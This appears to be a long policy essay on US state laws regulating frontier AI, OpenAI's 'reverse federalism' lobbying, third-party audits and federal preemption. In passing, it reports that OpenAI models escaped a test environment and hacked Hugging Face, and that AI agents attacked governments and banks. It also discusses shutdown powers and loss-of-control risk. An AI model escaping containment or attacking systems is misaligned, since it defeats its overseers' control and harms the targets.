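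The federal deadlock is real. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, thought federal legislation unlikely in the near term. Lehane says he would prefer a federal law, but he supports state laws because he thinks California, New York and Illinois were going to regulate anyway and only had to decide what kind of rules to choose.

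The usual evidence for the market step of the argument comes from *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026). It reports that California, New York and Illinois hold roughly 20% of the US population and, by Illinois lawmakers' estimate, roughly 40% of the US AI market. The population figure is right. California has about 39 million people, New York 20 million and Illinois 13 million, together 21% of the country's roughly 340 million.

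The 40% figure is much less reliable, because the lawmakers gave no method and "AI market" could mean several things. If it means spending by customers, those in the three states would have to spend about two and a half times as much per person as those elsewhere. Their large technology and finance industries make that possible, but nobody has shown it. If it means the revenue of AI companies by location, California alone might exceed 40%, since OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters there.

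The argument holds without the figure, though. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reasons that developers will offer their frontier models both in these states and nationwide, which makes the states' rules a national standard in practice. No large developer is likely to leave California to avoid publishing a document. But by the same reasoning, California's law alone would be enough. The New York and Illinois laws would keep rules in place if California repealed its law or lost it in court. They also add two attorneys general for enforcement and give the rules more political weight in Congress.

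OpenAI's compliance paperwork shows how matching legal texts save work. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, announced on May 28 (OpenAI, 2026), serves as both the company's frontier AI framework under California's law and its public summary under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The document covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. For all but manipulation, it sorts models into three capability tiers. Its definition of loss of control repeats California's list of crimes (murder, assault, extortion and theft).

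OpenAI could probably use much the same document in California, New York and Illinois, because New York's law covers the same ten matters as California's and Illinois's law draws on both. The document's introduction, however, names only the California and EU rules.

Lehane also claims that a patchwork of state laws would divert money from safety, especially at start-ups and small companies. The $500 million revenue threshold addresses most of this concern, as it does NetChoice's similar complaint in Tennessee. Most of the savings from matching laws go to a handful of very large companies.

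The last step, from the states to Congress, has the least evidence behind it. Lehane told Politico that he modeled the plan on data privacy, where technology lobbyists helped to pass nearly identical laws in many states. But Congress never passed a privacy law, so the precedent shows that an industry can spread one text among the states without getting a federal law.

When OpenAI proposed in June 2026 that Congress build on the three states' rules, only California's law was in force, and Governor Pritzker had not yet signed Illinois's SB 315. Its framework and audit duties don't begin until January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. Three legislatures had therefore passed the shared text, but it had barely been tried in practice.

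Even so, existing text helps people draft laws. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) judged that Congress could enact the transparency rules in OpenAI's federal proposal sooner than its other parts, because California's law and the EU code already provide templates.

### OpenAI's changes of position

OpenAI opposed state rules before it promoted them. Its lobbyists urged Newsom to veto SB 1047 in 2024, according to Politico. In March 2025 the company asked the White House to preempt state AI laws, which it said risked "bogging down innovation", as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides* (2025) reported.

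That August, while SB 53 was before California's Assembly, Lehane wrote to Newsom. His letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), proposed that developers who followed federal or international frameworks count as complying with state law. *The Safe Harbor Trap*, an essay by nomadsvagabonds, called this an attempt to weaken the bill in the name of harmonization.

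OpenAI went further in April 2026, when it backed Illinois's SB 3444, which would have protected frontier developers from liability for "critical harms". Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) includes among these an event that kills or seriously injures at least 100 people, property losses of $1 billion or more, and the use of AI to build weapons of mass destruction. A developer that had published the required documents would have been liable only if it had acted intentionally or recklessly, so victims of its carelessness could have recovered nothing from it.

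OpenAI testified for the bill, and Anthropic opposed it. Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*, interviewed two legal scholars who also objected. Anat Lior of Drexel University said that the law does not usually require proof of intent or recklessness when a company's activity is highly dangerous, and that proving intent in a case involving AI would be very hard. Gabriel Weil of Touro University called the approach "pretty indefensible", because a company would gain near-total protection in return for a very weak requirement. (Weil is not a neutral observer, as he has worked with lawmakers on bills to increase developers' liability.)

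In May OpenAI reversed itself. Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI told the Illinois Senate in written testimony that the company did not support the liability shield, according to a report by the publication Transformer reproduced in *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026). She wrote that OpenAI had backed SB 3444 because the bill contributed to a coordinated approach to safety, and that some people had mistaken the company's silence about the shield for an endorsement.

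This explanation is hard to accept in full. PPC Land describes the shield as the bill's central provision, and an OpenAI spokesperson had told Wired in April that the company supported the bill's approach. SB 3444 also differed from the California and New York laws, which have no such shield. But its option to qualify through EU rules or a federal agreement resembles what Lehane had requested from Newsom, so OpenAI may have had that kind of harmonization in mind.

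OpenAI then endorsed SB 315, which has no shield and adds a yearly outside audit. Anthropic endorsed it too. OpenAI's change surprised Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a safety group that had fought the company over SB 53 and received a subpoena from it. He told Politico that he had expected OpenAI to press Illinois to copy the other two laws, without audits. He called its earlier state lobbying "reactive and haphazard" and said its work in Illinois was more like a deliberate reset.

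Lehane gave a political reason for accepting stronger rules, saying that visible government oversight could help reverse growing public opposition to AI. OpenAI seems to have settled on reverse federalism as a strategy in 2026 and then described its past in those terms. In the interview, Lehane counted California and New York as early successes of the plan.

### The federal blueprint

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2, 2026) sets out what the company wants from Congress. It treats the three state laws as "the foundation for federal frontier safety legislation", and the duties it proposes include published frameworks, yearly audits, incident reports and whistleblower protection. It opposes "blanket safe harbors" from liability. Two months earlier, the company had supported a bill that contained one.

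The blueprint also gives a new role to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the US Department of Commerce that tests AI models. Once CAISI had enough expertise and staff, the most capable models would have to undergo its evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend safeguards but could not block a release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

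With this framework in place, Congress would preempt state laws that address "the same frontier safety risks". States could still legislate on other subjects, such as the protection of young people, energy and AI education. That would leave room for the child-safety rules that Lehane expects to matter more in Republican states.

OpenAI has therefore consistently wanted federal law to preempt state laws, but what it offers in return has changed. Its blueprint would replace the state laws with federal duties that in some respects go beyond them.

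### Supporters with their own reasons

State lawmakers had argued for a shared standard before Lehane's phrase became known. After Newsom signed SB 53, Gounardes and Bores, the sponsors of New York's RAISE Act, called on Hochul to sign their bill. In *California Shows Commonsense AI Safeguards are Possible. Now, New York Must Act*, they said that the two states could create a de facto national standard "in the absence of federal leadership". They wanted the two largest Democratic states to establish that developers must have a safety plan. They can't have meant that the two texts should be identical, because they were defending the RAISE Act as it stood before Hochul rewrote it.

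Pritzker and Senator Mary Edly-Allen, the Senate sponsor of SB 315, saw copying other states' law as a quick way to get protection that Washington had failed to provide. At the bill's signing, Pritzker said that Congress and the president ought to pass similar legislation but that many of them were captive to special interests that profit from a lack of regulation. Edly-Allen said Illinois would not wait for Congress. Their motives were not entirely separate from the industry's, however. CNHI, a newspaper group, reported that Illinois lawmakers sought a de facto national standard "at the urging of industry lobbyists".

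Some people who worry about catastrophic risk are also open to the federal bargain. The blogger thezvi wrote in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* that exchanging preemption for strong federal rules might be the "Minimum Viable Deal", if the details were good.

### A company that picks the text may pick a weak one

Critics object that reverse federalism lets a company choose how it is regulated. Calvin says that OpenAI worked to weaken SB 53 and then pressed Hochul to make New York's law similar to it. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Wants to Rewrite Its Washington Playbook With ‘Reverse Federalism’ Strategy* concluded that AI companies were "dictating their own rules". Newsom's spokesperson denied that any one interest had shaped his decisions, but Lehane himself told Politico that OpenAI had been particularly successful at influencing the two laws through the governors.

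The matching state privacy laws add to the worry, since privacy advocates widely saw them as favoring the industry, particularly because they prevented people from suing over violations. A single text also lets lobbyists focus their efforts in one place. Khan makes this point about common audit standards, which would spare companies duplicate work but be easier for the industry to shape.

OpenAI can answer that SB 315 is not the law a company would write for itself. AI safety organizations supported it, and TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that its auditors would have to make highly subjective judgments without national standards. SB 315 is also much stricter than SB 3444. This is good evidence against the charge that OpenAI controls the text, but it doesn't show that the text is strong. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, who helped shape SB 315, pointed out that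 an auditor only checks whether a company follows its own framework. A company could pass its audit and still release a dangerous model.

OpenAI has named its *Frontier Governance Framework* as its framework under California's law. It keeps a separate *Preparedness Framework* for practices that go beyond current legal requirements. The duty to comply therefore presumably covers the first document, but not stricter promises that appear only in the second.

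### Matching laws may lead to the end of state power

Another objection is that if the plan works and states copy California's law to fill a gap left by Congress, Congress may use that text to stop them from legislating on frontier safety again. Weinberg argues in *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug* that the risks from AI are too big for Congress to regulate alone.

Khan criticizes the timing. Congress can preempt state laws with one sentence of legislation, but CAISI would need years to develop its evaluations, and the market for qualified auditors barely exists. If preemption came first, the state laws would lose their force before the federal system worked. Khan also notes that the phrase "the same frontier safety risks" is not precisely defined, so courts could spend years deciding which state laws survive. And because a developer may proceed if CAISI misses its deadline,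 the evaluation requirement would be weakest when CAISI was busiest.

The blueprint partly addresses this by calling for preemption only with the federal framework "in place". But a framework could formally be in place long before CAISI can evaluate every major release. Congress could fix this by keeping each state duty in force until a working federal equivalent replaces it.

Defenders can also reply that Congress may preempt the states whether or not their laws match. Federal politicians have already tried and failed to impose a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. If preemption is coming anyway, three matching laws give the states a concrete minimum to demand in exchange. A state that doesn't expect preemption has more reason to worry, because matching laws make a federal replacement easier to write and so perhaps more likely.

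### A common text may preserve early mistakes

New York copied several gaps in California's text, including those on start-ups with little revenue and on thefts of model weights that have not yet hurt anyone. Once several states share the same text, a state that corrects a gap will no longer match the others. OpenAI's blueprint suggests a correction on theft, since it would have companies report unauthorized access to sensitive weights and doesn't mention a requirement of harm. But that correction would come from Congress, which the strategy assumes is deadlocked.

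Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, writes in the Daily Herald's *Illinois is showing the nation how to govern AI* that from 2029, Illinois officials must report every year on safety incidents and developments in AI safety, and recommend any changes to the law. California's yearly review of definitions starts in 2027. These reviews can identify mistakes, but legislatures still have to correct them.

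Illinois's audit requirement is a better answer. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* found that the three laws have nearly identical definitions, requirements and enforcement despite the audit. A state can evidently add a duty while keeping the shared definitions, so companies face one new task instead of a second system of rules.

Lehane's position on additions is less clear. He warns that extra provisions risk "policy creep", yet he lists independent audits among the core elements on which the three states have aligned, though only Illinois requires them. Taken literally, his standard would require California and New York to add audits to their laws.

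OpenAI moved some way toward that in September 2026, when it endorsed four more California bills, which Forkast says cover independent risk assessments, standards for AI auditors, child safety and biological threats. Forkast links the endorsements to an incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The incident may have hastened the endorsements, but it can't explain OpenAI's support for audits in Illinois, which came two months earlier. In August, OpenAI objected to Massachusetts's stricter proposal. Reverse federalism has no rule for distinguishing useful additions from policy creep, so a legislator who wants to improve the shared text can't know in advance whether OpenAI will welcome the change or object that it creates a patchwork.

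## The case for each state going further than the last

Some supporters of state regulation want each new state to go beyond California's law by keeping the shared definitions and adding a stronger duty. They have pressed most for an outside check, because a company can publish a safety plan without following it.

Anthropic, one of the companies these laws cover, holds this view. When it endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, it wrote that regulators should be able to update their rules as the technology advances. In 2026 Cesar Fernandez, its head of state and local government relations, told WIRED that transparency and self-reporting "are no longer sufficient safety measures" for the most powerful systems.

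Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project told Illinois senators that three leading developers had reported in their own evaluations that their models could give meaningful help in building a biological weapon, according to Shaw Local. The public depends on the companies for such findings. A company that tested less carefully would have less to report, and California's law does not ensure that anyone outside the company would notice.

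Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, reported that David Sacks, the White House's AI czar, accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", meaning shaping regulation for its own benefit. Sacks also blamed the company for a wave of state rules that he said was hurting start-ups. The charge fits the frontier laws poorly because they place their heaviest duties on Anthropic and exempt its smaller rivals from them.

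### How SB 315 passed

In April 2026, Anthropic was backing SB 3261, the Illinois bill that combined an audit with child safety plans (Fortune, 2026). That bill failed, but SB 315 also included an audit. Senator Mary Edly-Allen announced SB 315 on May 13 as part of an eight-bill package. At a committee hearing that day, the Senate's Republican leader, John Curran, complained that nothing in the text would stop "my next-door neighbor" from acting as an auditor.

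Senators amended the bill the following week, after requests and recommendations from Senate Republicans, Anthropic, the Secure AI Project and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency. The amendments made five main changes:

- They set out who may carry out an audit, what it should include and how to protect a company's proprietary information.
- They added requirements to the framework that developers must publish.
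- They required large frontier developers to file disclosure statements and pay fees toward the cost of administering the act.
- They moved the effective date from 2027 to 2028.
- They made clear that the act gives private citizens no right to sue.

According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the delay ended up covering only the act's framework and audit duties, which take effect in 2028. The rest of the act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

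The Senate passed the bill 52–5 on May 21, with all five votes against it coming from Republicans. The House passed it 110–0 on May 27, two weeks after the announcement, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. Pritzker signed it on July 6 with Anthropic representatives present.

Two weeks is very fast, but legislators had the California and New York laws to work from, and Edly-Allen's earlier bill had been in the Senate since February. Representative Daniel Didech, the House sponsor, had proposed a yearly audit fifteen months earlier in HB 3506, which stalled. The biggest difference this time was probably that OpenAI and Anthropic both testified for the bill. The amendments also helped by addressing some complaints about the audit without removing it.

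### What the audit covers

The audit duty works in five steps:

1. A company determines whether the duty applies. It does if the company develops frontier models and earned more than $500 million in the preceding year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).
2. The company publishes a frontier AI framework.
3. Every year, it hires an independent third party as its auditor.
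4. The auditor checks whether the company is following its framework and making the disclosures that the act requires.
5. The company handles the results under the act's rules on access, retention and publication, which Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* mentions in outline.

The publication rule suggests the public will see at least some of the results, but probably not all of them, given the amendment on proprietary information.

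A company might promise in its framework to test every new model for its ability to help make a biological weapon, and to add certain safeguards if the model scores above a set level. The auditor would check that the company ran the test and added the safeguards if the score required them. The auditor would not have to decide whether the test was any good or the level was too high. Wisor told WTOP that the next step should be outside evaluation of the risks themselves and of whether a model is ready for release.

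Even this limited check helps the attorney general, who alone can enforce the act and can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. An Illinois auditor has to look for broken promises every year, while California's attorney general would probably learn of one only through a whistleblower, a journalist or an accident.

WTOP also reported that New York requires a single audit when a company first becomes large enough to qualify, but MultiState found that no audit requirement remained in the state's law.

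The thresholds exclude most of the AI industry. A company that builds products on another developer's model and trains no models near the frontier has no audit duty, whatever its revenue. The low-revenue start-ups that California's law does not cover have no audit duty either.

### The dispute over audits

The American Innovators Network, which had also fought New York's RAISE Act, opposed the audit. Its executive director, Jeremy Kudon, called it an "expensive requirement" for start-ups with few or no lawyers. He also said it broke with the idea of three states following the same framework in the first years of frontier legislation.

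The $500 million revenue threshold resolves most of the first objection. Kudon replied that smaller companies adapting open-source models could meet the definition of a frontier developer, and that $500 million will seem smaller as the industry grows. Both may be true, but companies that grow past the threshold will be able to pay an auditor.

His second objection is stronger, because the audit requirement departs from the common text. But a company can meet that requirement with one extra contract a year, without rewriting its framework for Illinois.

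TechNet's complaint about subjective judgments is harder to dismiss. Its representative, Ninia Linero, made it on May 20, after the amendments had defined who may audit, so she evidently thought they had not solved the problem. An accountant can compare a company's books with detailed rules that the whole profession shares. According to the Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI legislation, the only generally recognized framework for managing AI risk is a voluntary one that the National Institute of Standards and Technology released in 2023. An auditor in Illinois will instead have to work largely from what the company wrote about itself, and if the company's framework promises "appropriate" safeguards, the auditor must decide what is appropriate.

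This also gives a cautious legal department a reason to prefer vague promises, because a company can fail an audit in more ways when its promises are specific. The added framework requirements might limit this vagueness, but a state can prevent it only by setting its own standards.

Didech defended the audit as practical. House legal staff and a working group of legislators had looked into whether anyone could do the work, and he said they found a growing number of "small boutique firms" as well as the large international accounting firms. On November 16, 2026, OpenAI named four outside organizations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, to assess its models and safeguards from inside the company, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. This partly supports Didech, since all four can examine advanced models. But testing a model is different from auditing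 a company's compliance, and the accounting firms that know how to audit have much less experience with frontier models.

Access may be a bigger problem than skill. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September that outside evaluators would have "employee-like access". Under the program OpenAI announced, Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company hasn't approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. The program shows how much an outside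 check depends on the company's terms when the law sets none, though it is voluntary and an Illinois auditor may get different access.

Auditors' financial interests create a further difficulty. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI laboratories so that the laboratories keep working with them. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) similarly says that claims about AI safety still rest on evaluations by the companies or by vendors they choose. The Transparency Coalition compares AI auditors with financial ones, who stake their reputations on each client's accounts, and cites the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving Enron's books. Andersen's collapse shows how much an auditor can lose, but fear for its reputation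 did not stop the firm from approving the books.

### Virginia and California turn to the auditors

If Illinois's law is weak because there are too few standards for auditors, another state can help by writing some. Virginia's HB 797, enacted in 2026, directs the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to study independent verification organizations, which are private bodies that check AI systems and would need a state license under the plan. The commission is to recommend legislation, and the Transparency Coalition expects legislators to consider a licensing bill in early 2027.

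California went further in September 2026 with two laws. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, asks the state's Government Operations Agency to convene working groups to set standards and procedures for independent verification organizations. His office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls it the first framework of its kind in the nation. AB 1405, by Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a state register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting AI audits.

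SB 813 seems to have started out more ambitious. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analyzed an apparently earlier version, which would have set up a commission to write minimum and advanced standards. The minimum standards would have tested whether an AI system met California's legal requirements, and the advanced standards whether it went substantially beyond them. Only the best-qualified auditors could have applied the advanced standards.

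As the Transparency Coalition describes them, neither law requires a frontier developer to hire an auditor. California has therefore regulated AI auditors without requiring frontier audits. Illinois requires those audits but has no comparable licensing system. The two states' rules could complement each other well. Most of the largest developers have their headquarters in California, so its register may determine who does much of the work that Illinois requires.

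### Massachusetts and the danger of the model itself

The Massachusetts Senate's proposal addresses Wisor's main criticism of the Illinois audit. It includes a similar yearly compliance review, but would also have outside organizations evaluate the catastrophic risks of a developer's frontier models at least every 120 days. They would do so independently of the developer's own guidelines, Ryan reported, and the public would see the findings. The state could not use those findings to halt development.

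The 120-day interval is easier to understand given Wisor's estimate that model capabilities double every four months. At that rate, they would double about three times between yearly audits.

Anthropic called the proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". OpenAI opposed it. Its head of state policy, Donnie Fowler, said that inconsistency between states "just means confusion". He compared an Illinois audit to a yearly car inspection that checks the brake lights and wipers, and the Massachusetts evaluations to taking apart and rebuilding the engine. OpenAI also warned that the reviews would slow the release of models that could help defend against cyberattacks.

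Even by this comparison, the two reviews examine different things, and a car with working brake lights can still have a dangerous engine. The warning about delay is fair but incomplete. The state could not block a model over a bad review, so any delay would come mainly from supporting the evaluators or from a company's reluctance to release a model they had criticized. The second kind of delay is arguably the purpose of the proposal.

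The proposal has not become law. The House had passed its own version of the economic development bill 148–2, according to Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Beacon Hill Roll Call, July 6-10* (2026). In August, House leaders and Governor Maura Healey still had to agree to the AI rules, and on November 16 the bill was still with a six-member conference committee. Legislators have until January 5, 2027, to reach a compromise and vote on it, but NEPM's *Pre-holiday crunch* (2026) reported no real sense of urgency among them.

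### Newsom's recommendations of November 2026

The most far-reaching proposals came from California, which had passed the first law. In September 2026, after AI agents had attacked governments, banks and private companies, Governor Newsom ordered a review of the state's AI safety rules. He released the recommendations on November 18. The state's Government Operations Agency wrote them with advice from four outside experts, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

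Their central idea is that the state, rather than each company, should set baseline safety standards, and that independent bodies should test compliance throughout a model's training, development and use. This would fill the largest gap in both SB 53 and the Illinois audit, which is that a company can comply by keeping its own weak promises.

The report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, also proposes an emergency power to shut down models. Officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or of a serious risk that humans will lose control. An order would take effect at once, but the developer could challenge it in court and seek a temporary injunction. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials would have to use the least restrictive effective measure and lift the order when the danger passed.

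CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* listed further recommendations:

- The state would license auditors and could revoke the license of one that lacked independence or expertise.
- It would consider assigning auditors to companies, so that companies no longer chose their own.
- Developers would have 48 hours to report a critical safety incident instead of 15 days.
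- Whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees.
- Developers would disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development.
- The state could limit the use of AI to design AI. The main worry is recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input.

Several of the recommendations would restore provisions that earlier bills lost, such as SB 53's protection for contractors and SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to switch models off. Newsom's new recommendations differ from SB 1047 in relying on licensed evaluators and court review. But he now supports letting state officials themselves order the shutdown of dangerous models, which is in one way a stronger power than anything in SB 1047 as the press described it at the time.

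AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes audits of frontier AI, praised the recommendations for classifying companies that spend heavily on AI research as large frontier developers, whatever their revenue. This would cover the well-funded start-ups that all three state laws now miss. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal policy group, liked the section on verification but noted that it leaves the legislature to decide who selects and pays the auditors. Those decisions are among the most important, given what Saurous said about soft pressure. Both comments appear in the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), a collection of favorable reactions.

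The recommendations have no legal force, and Newsom leaves office in January. His successor, Xavier Becerra, said California has the first frontier AI safety law in the country but "does not yet have the strongest", and promised to work quickly with legislators on standards, verification, incident reporting and shutdown authority. Legislators can introduce bills starting December 7. AVERI wants faster action and asked Newsom to call a special session or use his existing powers.

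### Anthropic's federal draft

Anthropic wants states to keep strengthening their laws only until Congress acts. In June 2026, it asked Congress not to block state AI laws before passing a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, according to Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws*. That autumn, Politico obtained a draft federal bill that the company had sent to a few congressional offices.

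The draft would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to suspend a model that posed an imminent danger of more than 50 deaths or severe injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Evaluators registered with the department would assess developers and their models, and developers could pay them directly if the fee did not depend on the result. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*, the bill would in return override state rules on public risk disclosures, third-party audits and incident reports. Those are the main duties in the California, New York and Illinois laws.

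Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objected to the high threshold and warned that the bill could stop states from passing stronger laws. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, responded that preemption should be narrow and that states could still legislate on child protection and whistleblowers. He promised to revise the text so that states clearly kept a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a lab's ability to shut down a model. thezvi, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, welcomed the promise but denied that the draft was the very strong federal standard Anthropic had said it would require.

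The draft goes further than the three state laws in one respect, since none of them lets an official or a court block a frontier model. But it falls well short of California's November recommendations, so a state that is still adding duties has reason to be wary, even of the developer that has encouraged it most.

### A steady increase or one added duty

The table sets out the steps that followed SB 53 and asks of each whether it puts a new duty on developers.

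| Step | New duty for developers | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New York's rewritten RAISE Act, March 2026 | Faster incident reports, ownership filings and fees | Law; takes effect January 2027 |
| Virginia's HB 797, 2026 | None | Law; study of licensing for auditors |
| Illinois's SB 315, July 2026 | Yearly compliance audit | Law; audits start in 2028 |
| Massachusetts Senate proposal, July 2026 | Risk evaluations every 120 days | In conference committee |
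| California's SB 813 and AB 1405, September 2026 | None; they regulate auditors | Law |
| California's recommendations, November 2026 | State safety standards, continuous testing, shutdown plans | Not law |

The laws states have passed add one substantial duty, along with some smaller ones in New York. The other enacted steps help create the auditors that duty requires. Both larger increases are still proposals.

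The wider record is also uneven. New York's legislature passed a ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models and then gave it up. Connecticut acted after California but enacted much less. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, observes that the heaviest state approaches have failed while more moderate ones have become law. On that evidence, legislators who want to go further do best by adding one provision at a time to a text that other states have already accepted, as Illinois did.

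Jon Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, asked during the Illinois debate whether these laws would lead to stronger ones or lock in modest standards. Since then, the pressure for stronger rules has come more from the attacks by AI agents in the summer of 2026 than from states trying to outdo each other. If California enacts Newsom's recommendations, the next big step will come from a state revising its own law, and the states that copied the 2025 version will have to decide whether to copy the new one.

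## The case against state laws on frontier models

The Trump administration, much of the technology industry and some policy scholars think states should not regulate frontier AI. Few of them oppose all regulation. NPR's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wants Congress to create one national framework to give companies certainty about the rules. The scholars Kevin Frazier, of the University of Texas School of Law, and Adam Thierer, of the R Street Institute, a think tank, also want a single national standard. They disagree with state legislators about who should write the rules and what should happen until Congress does.

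### A national market and a national-security matter

A developer trains a model once and then offers it everywhere, so a state rule about how the model is developed affects customers in all fifty states, unlike a rule about how a hospital in Nashville uses it. The federal government also normally handles the dangers covered by the frontier bills, such as biological weapons and large cyberattacks. In the framework it sent to Congress on March 20, 2026, the White House concluded that "states should not be permitted to regulate AI development", as quoted in *Tennessee SB 2171/HB 1898* (Bos, 2026), a letter for the trade group NetChoice. President Trump adds that a clutter of state rules is too risky in a race with China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump tried to block states from regulating AI* (2026).

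This argument is most convincing on reporting duties. The Tennessee and Nebraska bills would have made developers send a summary of their internal risk assessments to the state attorney general every three months. Few attorneys general employ weapons scientists, and each office that holds these summaries is another place they could leak from. NetChoice preferred a single federal channel for incident reports.

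Congress had not created one, however, as Republican state legislators have repeatedly pointed out. Representative Doug Fiefia of Utah told NPR that Congress was too gridlocked to act. Senator Angela Paxton of Texas said she would like a strong federal law but wanted states to keep their power until one existed. The Nebraska bill would even have let developers comply by following a federal standard if the attorney general found it at least as strict, according to the Nebraska Legislature's *Committee Statement LB1083* (2026). National security is a better reason to replace state reports with federal ones than to have no reports in the meantime.

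Justin Haskins of the Heartland Institute, a conservative think tank, uses the national market to argue for state laws. In the Washington Examiner's *Why is the White House trying to kill common-sense AI legislation* (2026), he points out that multinational companies often follow the strictest rules they face. If American states don't regulate AI, he argues, foreign governments will set the rules Americans live under. OpenAI's use of one document for both California and the European Union gives his argument some support.

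### Large states setting policy for the rest

Frazier and Thierer, in *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision*, object that a few states would set AI rules for the whole country. By their count, almost a quarter of the more than 1,000 AI bills then under consideration came from California, Colorado, Illinois and New York. A Texan who uses a model shaped by California's rules has no vote in California. Supporters of the frontier laws can hardly deny that one state's rules affect people in other states, since Lehane's reverse federalism depends on it.

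How much this matters depends on the rule. A ban on releasing a model, like the one in New York's original RAISE Act, could keep a product from people in Texas. A duty to publish a safety plan lets Texans read the plan and doesn't limit what they can use, unless the cost of complying changes what the company releases. Frazier and Thierer's main evidence of cost is a forecast that Colorado's act on algorithmic discrimination would reduce employment by more than 30,000 jobs and output by $5.5 billion, but the frontier laws don't address algorithmic discrimination.

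Opponents also argue that new rules are unnecessary because every state already has consumer protection and civil rights laws. Those laws can punish a company that deceives or harms people, but they don't generally require a developer to disclose what it found when it tested a model for dangerous abilities, a gap the frontier bills address.

The complaint about Democratic states is awkward for the White House, because Republicans in Utah, Tennessee and Nebraska were trying to pass much the same rules, which would have made the emerging national standard bipartisan. To the extent that the administration stopped them, it left the standard to the states Frazier and Thierer distrust.

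### Start-ups that build on large models

NetChoice asked Tennessee's senators to imagine a Nashville start-up with a dozen employees and $3 million in seed funding that builds AI tools for hospital discharge planning. It claimed the state's bill would force this company to hire auditors and write catastrophic-risk assessments. The claim is wrong, because the company's revenue would be far below $25 million, the lower of the bill's two revenue thresholds.

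NetChoice made a better argument that state rules could hurt businesses that depend on someone else's model. A Knoxville accountant who uses AI for bookkeeping could lose features if the large providers disabled them in Tennessee to avoid the chatbot rules, while a bigger competitor with its own AI system would keep its features. Start-ups could also pay more for access if developers passed on their legal costs.

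Rules on large developers can therefore affect small companies, but the size of the effect is uncertain. A developer that has published a framework for California could reuse most of it in Tennessee, so the extra cost to pass on would probably be small. NetChoice named no company that had withdrawn a feature from California, where similar frontier duties were already in force. In its fiscal note on Utah's bill, the Utah Legislature (2026) said the bill could cause a "medium increase in the regulatory burden" for residents or businesses, but this rating does not measure what start-ups would pay.

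### Whether disclosure is a modest demand

Republican sponsors defend their bills as asking very little of companies. Fiefia told a Utah committee that his bill would not touch development or micromanage algorithms (Cabrera, 2026, *As White House blocks Utah AI bill*). It asked companies to explain how they would keep children and the public safe, and to report incidents. Andrew Doris of the Secure AI Project made a similar case in Nebraska. He said most legislators lack the expertise to write technical rules, so developers should write their own and the state should hold them to their promises.

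Bos replies that publishing a promise has legal consequences. Tennessee's bill defined the risks to children partly in the language of injury lawsuits, covering harm that would count as intentional or reckless on the chatbot's part. A company would have to publish its plan for preventing such harm. If a child was harmed, the family's lawyers could use the plan to show what the company had known and promised. Only the attorney general could enforce the bill itself, but ordinary negligence suits would become easier to win.

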